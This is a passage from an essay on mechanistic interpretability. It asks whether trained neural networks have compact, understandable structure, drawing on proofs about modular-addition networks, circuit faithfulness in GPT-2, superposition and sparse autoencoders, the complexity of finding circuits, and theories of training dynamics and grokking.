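Even these tiny networks contain something that is hard to compress. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is almost entirely one pattern, in which a number's score depends only on its size. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Gross told Filan he thought keeping only this pattern would improve the networks, which would mean that the remainder does nothing by the usual standard of ablation.

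However, a proof has to show that the remainder does nothing. Multiplying the matrices out would show this, but it makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this by simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification left a small remainder that looked random, which they call structureless noise, and they had to assume that the four remainders combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

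A sum of random numbers has the same problem. Suppose we add 10,000 numbers, each randomly 0.01 or −0.01. The total will typically be within 1 or 2 of zero, but it could be as high as 100. If the signs have no pattern, the only way to be certain of the total is to add all the numbers.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such noise stays small as it passes through a network. In the interview, Gross said that multiplying the matrices would be manageable even in a large model if nothing separated them. But large models have neurons between the matrices, and a proof would have to consider all the ways those neurons might respond.

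Structureless noise is a mild kind of mess because it adds a lot to a description of the network's exact activity but almost nothing to a description of its answers. A theory of intelligence could ignore this noise, just as a physicist can state the gas laws without tracking every molecule. The noise is a much bigger obstacle for someone who needs a guarantee. Gross suggested proving what can be proved about the structured parts and estimating the rest by sampling, which gives up certainty about the worst case.

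### When the remainder has a structure

Later work has explained some of what a short description leaves out. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) re-examined transformers that add modulo 59 by the pizza algorithm, which averages two points on a circle and then doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the network on all the input pairs, but this did not explain how the full layer of neurons doubles the angle.

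Let θ be the angle for a + b and γ the angle for a possible answer c. After the averaging, the network has a point in the direction θ/2 (or directly opposite). Each neuron has its own phase φ, and its response to this point is proportional to cos(θ/2 + φ), with negative values turned into zero. It then changes the score of answer c in proportion to cos(γ + 2φ). Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and that the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum of their effects would become an integral over a full turn:

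∫ max(0, cos(θ/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(θ − γ)

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The real network has only 512 neurons, so each one acts like a rectangle used to estimate the area under a curve.

The integral gives a good estimate, with an average error over all inputs of between 3% and 5% at the four frequencies the network uses. The error bound that Yip and colleagues could prove without running every input was much larger, between 48% and 70%, where 100% would mean that the proof gave no information. They attribute the difference to overlaps and spaces between the rectangles, which partly cancel in ways that they could not calculate efficiently.

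The account also holds for most networks trained from other random starting points. In 100 of 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output, as the integral requires. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions.

The network's scores were also puzzling. The clock formula explained 98% of their variance, while the pizza formula, which works poorly for numbers opposite each other on the circle, explained only 86%.

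Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a faint second wave in the neurons, usually at twice the main frequency. When the numbers are exactly opposite, the main wave contributes nothing, but the second wave helps most and raises the score of the right answer. The main waves alone leave 14% unexplained. Including the second wave is a small addition to the description, yet it removes most of the error, as we would expect if researchers had only partly described a compact mechanism.

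### How complete a circuit is

Language models are too large for proofs of this kind, so researchers usually test an explanation by ablating everything it leaves out. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied the sentences that Sun and Toneva later used, where the model has to work out that John gives the drink to Mary. They believed it was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model end to end. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from him, and others copy the remaining name.

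Researchers call a circuit faithful if it behaves like the full model when they neutralise everything else. For this task, the usual measure is the lead that the correct name has over the other name:

faithfulness = (lead in the circuit alone / lead in the full model) × 100%

The circuit scored 87%. Wang and colleagues took their tests as support for the explanation, but also as a sign that gaps remained.

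Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the score depends heavily on how the test is done. It rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activity with values from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every position instead of only those outside the circuit. The version that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Seven earlier studies of language models had each used a different combination of these choices.

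The score even depends on whether we average the leads before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the full model's. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 0.5 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

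Some of this variation comes from ambiguity about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. Its weights came from a program instead of training, so the researchers knew exactly how it worked. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activity with zeros removes that information, so the connection seems essential, but replacing it with the activity from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary.

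Both tests are legitimate, but they define the task differently. For GPT-2, one kind of ablation tests whether the circuit explains both why the model outputs a name and which name it outputs, while another tests only whether the circuit explains which name the model outputs, given that it outputs one.

We therefore can't infer from a score of 87% what share of the model somebody understands, even for this one type of sentence, or how many circuits like this a complete account of GPT-2 would need. The compact-pieces view predicts that the list of circuits would keep growing as researchers study more behaviours, but testing this would require a measure that covers ordinary text.

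### Superposition and the price of readable features

Researchers have to find the right units for describing a model's activity before they can judge how messy it is. Individual neurons are often poor units because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks in 2022.

Suppose a network has two neurons but must represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. It reads a feature by measuring how far the activity points in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero leaves the correct answer. If two features are active, both still register, but at 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel and every reading is 0. The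 scheme works well only if the features are rarely active together.

Superposition makes a network look messier than it is. In this example, a researcher who recorded each neuron separately would find it responding to a mix of unrelated things, even though three directions describe the arrangement exactly. Large models have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

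The small overlaps do cause problems. In the interview with Filan, Gross described a second kind of noise, which comes from circuits that do something important elsewhere and so can't simply be removed. Checking directly that a million features barely overlap would require comparing about 500 billion pairs.

The most common tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers can then put the rewritten activity back into the model and measure how much the loss rises on ordinary text, instead of on one type of sentence.

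In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they passed GPT-4's activity through it, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. As a rule of thumb, model size and training data should grow in proportion, so a tenth of the computation corresponds to a model about a third the size, trained on about a third as much text.

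This is a large loss, especially since the dictionary replaced the activity at only one point in the model. The rest of GPT-4 ran as usual, and the test didn't require an explanation of how the model computes one set of features from another. The dictionary is also not a short description, since even at 1,000 numbers per feature it would contain 16 billion numbers.

However, only a few features are active on any one token. According to Gross, a compact proof compresses the work of running a network on all its inputs, so an explanation can contain more numbers than the network and still be useful if it needs few of them at a time. By this standard, features may simplify a model's computation without providing a short description of the model.

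The missing performance could come from rare features that a larger dictionary might include. It could also come from structure that a list of separate directions represents badly, such as the circles on which models arrange months. Yip and colleagues cite evidence that dictionary features don't fully capture the structure of large models. The figure for GPT-4 comes from one 2024 dictionary, so it sets an upper limit on the performance that even the best dictionary must lose, but doesn't estimate how messy the model is.

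### Several explanations for one network

Even an explanation with no errors may not be the only one. Sun and Toneva report a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits can fit one algorithm, and several algorithms can fit one circuit. The problem affects researchers who start from a candidate algorithm as well as those who start from a circuit.

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates part of the problem. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one input is 1. The first neuron outputs the sum of the inputs. The second outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts twice the second neuron's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is more than a half.

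One researcher might say that the network checks two logical conditions, that at least one input is on and that not both are. Another might say that it adds modulo 2 and uses the second neuron to wrap around. Both accounts predict every answer, and they predict the same result when someone replaces either neuron's activity with its activity on a different input, so this kind of intervention can't distinguish them.

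Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. They may be right, but two explanations can still fit the same model equally well.

This weakens confident claims on both sides. If a clean algorithm fits a network, the network can be described that way, but the fit perhaps doesn't show that this is the best account of what the network does. Listing thousands of heuristics doesn't rule out a shorter description of the same neurons, as the work on waves in Llama's arithmetic showed. If two accounts leave the same errors, description length is a reason to prefer the shorter one, but it doesn't prove that the network uses one algorithm and not the other.

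### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation may also exist but be impossible to find in a reasonable time. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied the search for the smallest circuit that can reproduce a network's output by itself. The circuit has to match the network on a single input in one version of the problem and on every possible input in the other.

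They proved that both versions are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Trying every subset of 512 neurons would take about 10¹⁵⁴ tests.

In one proof, Adolfi and colleagues build a network from a known hard problem, which is to decide whether a crowd contains k people who all know one another. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. A circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons can reproduce the network's output if and only if the crowd contains such a group. For a group of four, the circuit would have 12 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find these groups quickly, and computer scientists have good reason to doubt that any method can.

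The problem remains hard even if the circuit is small and the network has few inputs, few outputs and small weights. According to Adolfi and colleagues, even finding an approximate solution is infeasible in general.

This result weakens claims that a network is messy more than claims that it is clean. Researchers find circuits using shortcuts that can't guarantee the smallest one, so a large published circuit may contain a much smaller one that does the same job. Once someone finds a small circuit, they can easily check that it matches the network on any particular input, though checking every input may be far harder.

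Adolfi and colleagues' proofs also concern the worst case. A network built to encode a puzzle about a crowd may be much harder to analyze than one produced by training, and researchers did find the circuit for modular addition. The theorems don't establish how often training produces networks that are easy to describe.

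## When training produces compact structure and when it does not

The addition networks have a short description and Othello-GPT doesn't so far, although both tasks have short rules. Part of the difference may come from training, which arrives at one of a huge number of weight settings that would perform the task. Some researchers have worked out mathematically what training should produce in simple cases. Others have changed the training and compared the resulting networks.

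### Why addition networks learn waves

Nanda and colleagues showed that their transformer uses sine and cosine waves to add, but they didn't explain why training produced this method. Other networks can add perfectly without such clean waves.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that waves give the largest margin among networks whose weights have the same total size. The margin is the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer, on whichever sum in the table has the smallest lead. The networks must have the same total weight size because doubling every weight would increase the lead without improving the method.

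Weight decay leads training to favour a large margin, which is the correct answer's lead in score over the runner-up. Without a penalty on large weights, the network could keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. With the penalty, the best compromise is a network that gets the largest possible lead from a given total weight. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best network approaches the largest possible.

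The proof covers networks with one layer of neurons that square their inputs. It requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 when the modulus p is 113. In every such network with the largest margin, each neuron's input and output weights are waves of a single frequency, and each frequency has at least one neuron.

The argument works like a game in which an opponent chooses the sums to test and a designer chooses the weights. Because the addition table looks the same from every starting point, Morwani and colleagues guess that the opponent should test all sums equally often. The average lead then splits into a separate contribution from each neuron, and the best single neuron is a wave. Combining waves of all frequencies gives every sum the same lead, so the opponent has no reason to favor any of them, which confirms the guess.

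This theorem describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not reach. It also measures the total size of the weights in an unusual way. The best network in the theorem must use every frequency, while the main transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five out of 56. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the transformer had a different design and an ordinary penalty on weight size, but the theorem doesn't explain why five frequencies were enough.

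He and colleagues studied wide single-layer networks that do use every frequency, and worked out what the neurons compute together. If the neurons square their inputs and their waves start at evenly spread points, the score for answer c is proportional to

score(c) ∝ −1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer 8 gets 10.5, the answers 6 and 10 get 4.75, and everything else gets −1. The two false peaks come from the same dependence on a − b that weakens the pizza algorithm. They do no harm if the weights are large enough, because exponentiating the scores makes the true peak dominate.

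A network trained with neurons that turn negative inputs into zero still got every sum right when its neurons were switched after training to square their inputs or take absolute values. When the neurons cubed their inputs or passed them on unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The algorithm therefore needs only the part of the neurons' function that gives the same output for an input and its negative.

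### Deriving the waves from the addition table

He and colleagues also tracked how each wave grew during training, but they wrote the weights as mixtures of waves from the outset. Although any list of numbers can be written this way, the choice relied on knowing in advance that waves were the right components. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derived the waves from the addition table.

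Each neuron in their network has a weight u_a for each possible first number a, v_b for each second number b, and w_c for each answer c. It receives u_a + v_b, applies a smooth function σ, and adds w_c · σ(u_a + v_b) to the score of answer c. All the weights start close to zero. In the simplest version of the argument, the network trains on the whole table.

At the start, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Each example therefore raises the score of its own answer and lowers all the scores by a smaller, equal amount. For inputs near zero,

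σ(h) ≈ c₁h + (c₂/2)h²

so a neuron's output contains terms in u_a, v_b, u_a², v_b² and the product u_a·v_b. Now take all the examples whose answer is c. Every value of a occurs exactly once among them, and so does every value of b. A term that involves only one of the two numbers adds up to the same total for every answer, and the uniform lowering of the scores cancels it. Only the product survives. The same reasoning applies to the other weights, and gives

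dw_c/dt = C Σ_a u_a · v_(c−a) − λw_c

du_a/dt = C Σ_b v_b · w_(a+b) − λu_a

dv_b/dt = C Σ_a u_a · w_(a+b) − λv_b

where C is a positive constant, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the subscripts wrap round at p. (Each line also has a correction that is the same for all values of its subscript, which drops out below.)

Each sum multiplies one list of weights by a shifted copy of another, so it helps to find lists that shifting barely changes. Suppose moving a list q along by one place only multiplies it by a number ω, so that q(y + 1) = ω·q(y). After p moves the list is back where it started, so ωᵖ = 1. The solutions are ω = e^(2πir/p) for whole numbers r, and the corresponding lists are waves that complete r full cycles in p steps. Longer shifts are repeated one-place shifts, so the same waves work for all of them. The Fourier waves therefore come from the table, which was the only thing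 anyone put in.

Let û, v̂ and ŵ be the complex numbers that record the size and phase of wave r in the three lists. For every r except zero, the equations become

dû/dt = C·ŵ·v̂* − λû

dv̂/dt = C·ŵ·û* − λv̂

dŵ/dt = C·û·v̂ − λŵ

where the star reverses the sign of the phase. No other frequency appears, so each wave grows or shrinks independently of the rest.

Write A, B and G for the three sizes, and δ for the phase of û plus the phase of v̂ minus the phase of ŵ. Separating phases from sizes gives

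dδ/dt = −C · sin δ · (BG/A + AG/B + AB/G)

dA/dt = C · B · G · cos δ − λA

and similar equations for B and G. The bracket in the first equation is always positive, so δ moves towards zero from any starting point except exactly half a turn. The output phase therefore becomes the sum of the two input phases, which is the rule that Swaroop used to rebuild addition networks.

The sizes decide which frequency a neuron ends up with. If the phases are aligned and the three sizes are equal, then dA/dt = CA² − λA. Without weight decay, the solution is

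A(t) = A₀ / (1 − C·A₀·t)

which becomes infinite at time 1/(C·A₀). Suppose C is 1 and two waves in the same neuron start at sizes 0.10 and 0.08. At time 9.9, the larger has grown to 10 and the smaller only to 0.38. A lead of 25% has become a lead of more than 25 to one, so the neuron is now almost a pure wave. (Real weights don't become infinite, because the approximation fails once they are large.)

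### How far the derivation can be trusted

In Wang and colleagues' networks, the approximate direction of change closely matched the real one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. In a stricter check, they trained 50 neurons on addition modulo 7 and also ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About 25 of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the right one for 93% of them. This is a small sample, and guessing would be right about a third of the time because there are only three frequencies at this modulus.

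The more impressive test used XOR. To combine two numbers by XOR, a computer writes them in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). The same derivation predicts that the weights should form patterns of +1 and −1, known as the Hadamard basis, instead of waves. In each pattern, a number's sign depends on whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in certain binary places. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR for numbers from 0 to 63, neurons with these patterns appeared and grew as accuracy rose. Most interpretability results describe a network after it has been trained, but here the theory predicted the structure in advance.

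The derivation needs σ to have a squared term. The function tanh has none, and networks with it generalised poorly in these experiments. But Swaroop's tanh networks learned to add almost perfectly, so training can evidently find a solution that doesn't need one. The most common function, which turns negative sums into zero, has a corner at zero, so the derivation doesn't cover it, although networks that use it behaved much like those the derivation does cover.

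### What weight decay does

In the simplified equation, a wave grows only if CA² is greater than λA, so its starting size must exceed λ/C. With λ at 0.09 in the example above, the wave that starts at 0.10 grows and the one that starts at 0.08 dies out. Weight decay sets the minimum starting size, and the random starting weights determine which waves exceed it.

Wang and colleagues tested different strengths of weight decay on a network learning addition modulo 113. They trained it on 80% of the addition table and replaced one in ten of the training answers with a random number.

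| Weight decay | Correct training examples | Corrupted training examples | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% right |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Almost all memorised | Almost all right |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Almost all right |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

The network memorised everything when there was no weight decay, and all its weights shrank to nothing when there was too much. At 0.0005 it kept the rule and dropped the errors, as if someone had looked for the shortest description of the table and accepted a few wrong entries. In the second row, the network learned the rule and also stored the exceptions. One network can therefore hold both a compact procedure and a long list, which is roughly what people who hold the compact-pieces view expect of language models.

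He and colleagues divide grokking into stages according to the balance between lowering the loss and shrinking the weights. In their example, the network first memorised the training sums while many frequencies grew in each neuron at different rates. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the strongest kept growing, and the loss on unseen sums dropped sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominated and the last errors slowly disappeared. This agrees with Swaroop's finding that traces of the algorithm exist long before the network can use them.

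In the early stage, the network first memorised sums such as 3 + 5 whose mirror image, 5 + 3, was also in the training set. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training sums without a mirror image fell to zero, and it memorised those only later.

### Freeborn's conditionality thesis

These results concern one family of tasks. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn proposes a general account of when networks find a single rule. He compares a student who has memorised hundreds of sums with one who has learned to carry. Both may pass the same test, but only the second can do sums she hasn't seen before.

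His thesis is that networks end up with a patchwork of local solutions by default, for three reasons:

- A patchwork is available. Large networks have enough room to treat each region of their inputs separately, and can even memorise random labels.
- Training finds it first. Gradient descent makes small improvements, and it is easier to fix one region than to discover that many regions follow the same rule.
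- A patchwork is stable. Once the network gets every training example right, the training objective gives it almost no reason to reorganise.

A network therefore usually learns a unified solution only if training keeps pushing it towards simplicity and the domain has a regularity that the network can represent. Freeborn suggests more tentatively that the input format matters too.

The weight-decay experiment fits the claim about stability very well, since the network without weight decay never moved on from memorising. Wang and colleagues also found that, early in training, loss fell faster on corrupted examples than on correct ones, which helps explain why memorising can come first. The faster fall seems backwards because the corrupted answers follow no rule.

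Their explanation is that, early in training, learning one example helps the network learn another if the two share an input number and have the same answer. No two examples in a correct addition table meet this condition, because changing one number changes the sum. In a full table with a tenth of the answers randomised, a corrupted example has about two such matches on average and a correct one has about 0.2, so the corrupted examples are easier to learn at this stage.

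Branton DeMoss and colleagues measured the simplicity of networks in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) by estimating how far they could compress the weights without much loss of performance. The compressed size approximates the network's description length. Complexity rose while the networks that grokked were memorising, then fell as they began to generalise. It stayed high in networks trained without regularisation, which never generalised. This supports Freeborn's reading of grokking as a change from a long description to a short one.

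Other evidence fits Freeborn's account less well. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised at once when the training set covered most of the addition table. Whether Gibson and colleagues' networks memorised depended on how varied their data were, and some learned the general method first and then switched to recall, the reverse of the order Freeborn describes. Varied data can apparently have some of the effect that he attributes to weight decay. He may be right that adding weights won't cure fragmentation, but developers who make models bigger usually train them on more text as well.

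Freeborn's main contrast is with arithmetic in language models, where Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of heuristics. He gives three reasons for them: heuristics are good enough for the training objective, training puts no specific pressure on the model to simplify its arithmetic, and the models split numbers into several tokens. The third reason doesn't apply to that experiment, which used only numbers that fit in a single token. The second also looks weaker given the small shared adder that Feucht and colleagues found. Training may favor such an adder in a model that uses addition for many purposes, even without a reward for simplicity.

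The thesis is also hard to refute. If a network fails to find a short rule, someone can always say that the pressure was too weak or that the network couldn't represent the regularity. The thesis would be more informative if researchers could measure both the pressure and what the network can represent before training, as Wang and colleagues did in a limited way when they predicted the patterns for XOR.

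### Two networks that draw the same skull

Weight decay changes how strongly training favours simple solutions. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) looked at the bigger change of having no fixed target.

The study used small networks that each draw one picture. A network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel gives the whole picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way, so a person can see how the network builds up its image.

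The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program produced a new generation by slightly changing the parents' networks. The networks started small and sometimes gained new neurons. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, so someone whose egg had begun to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot instead. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

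Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The resulting image looked practically identical to the original.

The bred network was symmetric from its early layers, and separate neurons handled the outline, the eyes and the mouth. It used only 24 distinct patterns. The trained copy contained many more patterns, few of which resembled any part of a skull, and it showed no left-right symmetry until the output.

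The weight-sweep test varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, changing some weights opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing one made it wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the picture with no obvious meaning and nearly always broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the structure of the copy a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected places, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each idea occurs once and can change without affecting unrelated ones. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, even in large models.

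The experiment shows that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee a tidy internal structure. Performance was the same on every possible input, so good performance alone doesn't justify inferring compact principles. But there are several reasons to doubt that the result extends to language models.

The networks are tiny, and the published comparison centres on the skull, with two more pictures in an appendix. All three were notable finds from a site that produced thousands of interesting images. The researchers chose which sweeps to show, but they also published the full set. They say they tried to show each network at its best and that their choices are representative of most sweeps. The copy still looked disorderly when they combined its neurons differently and when they changed many weights at once.

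The sweep test may also favour the bred networks. Picbreeder makes new pictures by altering networks, and people keep the results they like. A skull network therefore descends from a long line of networks that produced something interesting when their weights changed. It has in effect been selected many times for doing well on something like a weight sweep, while the copy was trained only to match the pixels, so the difference between them is less surprising.

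Bloated networks may result from aiming straight at a target rather than from gradient descent itself. In a 2011 study that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm with a particular picture as a fixed target, and the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals. The original skull's ancestors had become symmetric, and then face-like, well before anything resembled a skull, so later changes could build on both. By analogy, a language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus.

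There is less direct evidence from language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that a newer model might still have the fracture even though it answers correctly. The skull shows that this is possible, so correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

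The modular addition networks are the clearest exception. Ordinary gradient descent towards one fixed objective produced a single procedure for every sum. But these networks had to predict sums that weren't in their training data, while the skull network was trained on every pixel. A network that never has to handle a new case gains nothing from encoding the resemblance between the left and right sides. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric, which would test this explanation.

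### Training for smaller circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make training produce more compact structure. They trained small language models on computer code and forced almost all of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Then they removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

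The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss, and people could follow many of them connection by connection. A good part of the complexity in an ordinary model's circuits is therefore unnecessary for tasks like these.

For a model of a given size, sparser weights made predictions worse. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. They also chose narrow tasks by hand, so the result doesn't show that everything the model does would break up into small circuits.

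Circuit size is also a limited guide to which algorithm a network has learned. In experiments by Sager and colleagues, every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier algorithm, but depending on the rule, it was spread over the equivalent of about 120 to 254 of a layer's 256 neurons. They traced the difference to the learning signal each neuron receives. A neuron stays in use if this signal is strong relative to weight decay. Standard training sends strong signals to some neurons and weak ones to others, and those with weak signals fall out of use.

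To test this, they rescaled every neuron's signal to the same strength without changing its direction. Nearly all the neurons then stayed in use. When they made the same change to a network that had already grokked, the algorithm spread over almost the whole layer within 300 epochs, and accuracy on unseen sums stayed above 98%. Rescaling neurons in groups of eight or more made almost no difference, because the strong neurons in each group kept their advantage.

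The effect is large enough to mislead someone who compares circuits. Sager and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could from layers of 2,048 while keeping accuracy at 95%. Networks with standard training were left with 33 to 98 neurons, and those trained with equal signals were left with 138 to 229, although both used the same algorithm. The neglected neurons still helped concentrated networks learn subtraction, and removing them eliminated about two thirds of those networks' head start on the task.

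The rediscovery view is mainly about the algorithm's formula, which these changes do not affect. The number of neurons, if used to judge compactness, partly reflects a side effect of the training settings.

The learning rule mattered more in some cases. Four of the rules Sager and colleagues tried fitted the training examples but got almost no unseen sums right within 15,000 epochs. One of them, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of the network's own. The likely reason is that once a network fits its examples, weight decay removes weights that don't affect the fit, but a learning signal that isn't a true gradient can hold those weights in place. Pressure towards simplicity is therefore not enough if the rest of the learning rule cancels it.

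### A theory of training

The derivation for modular addition takes about a page and explains the single frequencies, the matching phases and the survival threshold. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) claims more broadly that the training process may have a compact theory, whether or not the trained networks are compact themselves. Such a theory would explain how data, design and learning rule together determine what a network learns. It would cover more than a single network, but not every possible intelligent system.

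The XOR result is a small example of what this could offer, because the same equations predicted different structures for different tasks. The condition Sager and colleagues found also held outside arithmetic. In a language model with 30 million weights, 24% of neurons were nearly unused under one common form of weight decay. When the researchers balanced the decay for each neuron, that share fell to 1.3% and the model's predictions improved slightly.

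These successes may depend on special conditions. Wang and colleagues assume a two-layer network with small starting weights, and don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training. The theory from He and colleagues explains why each neuron settles on one frequency, but which frequency depends on chance. It therefore predicts the kind of network that training will produce, but not many of its details. The skull networks add another difficulty, because a complete theory would have to account for how a network reaches its target as well as the target itself.

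The data are probably the largest obstacle. The equations Wang and colleagues use depend on statistics of the training set, such as how often each answer follows each input. For addition, these statistics reduce to a single shift repeated p times, which is why the solutions are waves. Researchers first developed the method to study how language models represent words, so it isn't limited to arithmetic. But the corresponding statistics for ordinary text would fill an enormous table with no known short description. Even if the equations stayed a few lines long, their solution could be as complicated as the table.

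## What the findings count for in the dispute

The equations that govern training can be much shorter than a description of the trained network. People on every side of the dispute can accept this and still disagree about how strongly the circuits found so far support a clean theory of intelligence.

### Deep learning as a search for short programs

The most ambitious version of the rediscovery view treats deep learning as program synthesis, a search through possible programs for one that fits the data. Its supporters think training favours simple programs, which would explain why networks succeed on examples they haven't seen. On this account, the algorithm for modular addition is an unusually readable example of what successful networks generally learn.

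The ideal behind this hypothesis is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s and which AIXI uses to make its predictions. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The total weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. Suppose that a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 eight times and then only 1s. After eight repetitions both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. The prediction that 0 comes next therefore gets far more support.

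Solomonoff induction has a guarantee that holds for any sequence. If a rival predictor is a 1,000-bit program, Solomonoff induction needs at most about 1,000 bits more than the rival to encode the whole sequence. Over a million observations, that is a thousandth of a bit each. However, no computer can carry out the method exactly, and even the approximate versions take exponential time.

In a 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, Sam Altman asked the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam why unsupervised learning works. Selsam answered "compression" and called Solomonoff induction the ideal intelligence. If networks approximate this ideal with a reasonable amount of computation, part of a clean theory of intelligence has existed for decades. The missing part would be an explanation of how gradient descent produces this approximation.

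Besides modular addition, supporters point to image recognition. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, and traced the weights between its layers. A car detector took its inputs from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, with those parts arranged as they would be on a car. Those detectors relied on simpler ones for edges and curves, which the network also used to recognise other things.

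But one defender of the hypothesis concedes that such clean and complete results are very rare and can't show whether this kind of structure is typical. The case therefore relies heavily on indirect evidence. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on correctly labelled pictures, then trained the same design on randomly labelled ones. The network fitted both sets almost perfectly, but it did well on new pictures only when it had been trained on the correct labels. It was the same size both times, so size can't explain the difference. A preference for simple programs can explain it, because real labels follow fairly short rules and random labels don't.

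Researchers have other explanations for the same result. Some think training tends to find solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, and that these solutions generalise well. The experiment supports the idea that training favours some kind of simplicity, but it doesn't show that the networks learned anything a person would recognise as a program.

Even if the hypothesis is right, networks need not be compact. Solomonoff induction gives the most weight to the shortest program that fits the data, and for a large collection of human writing that program might still take billions of bits. To get from program synthesis to the rediscovery view, supporters also have to show that short, general procedures account for much of what the program does.

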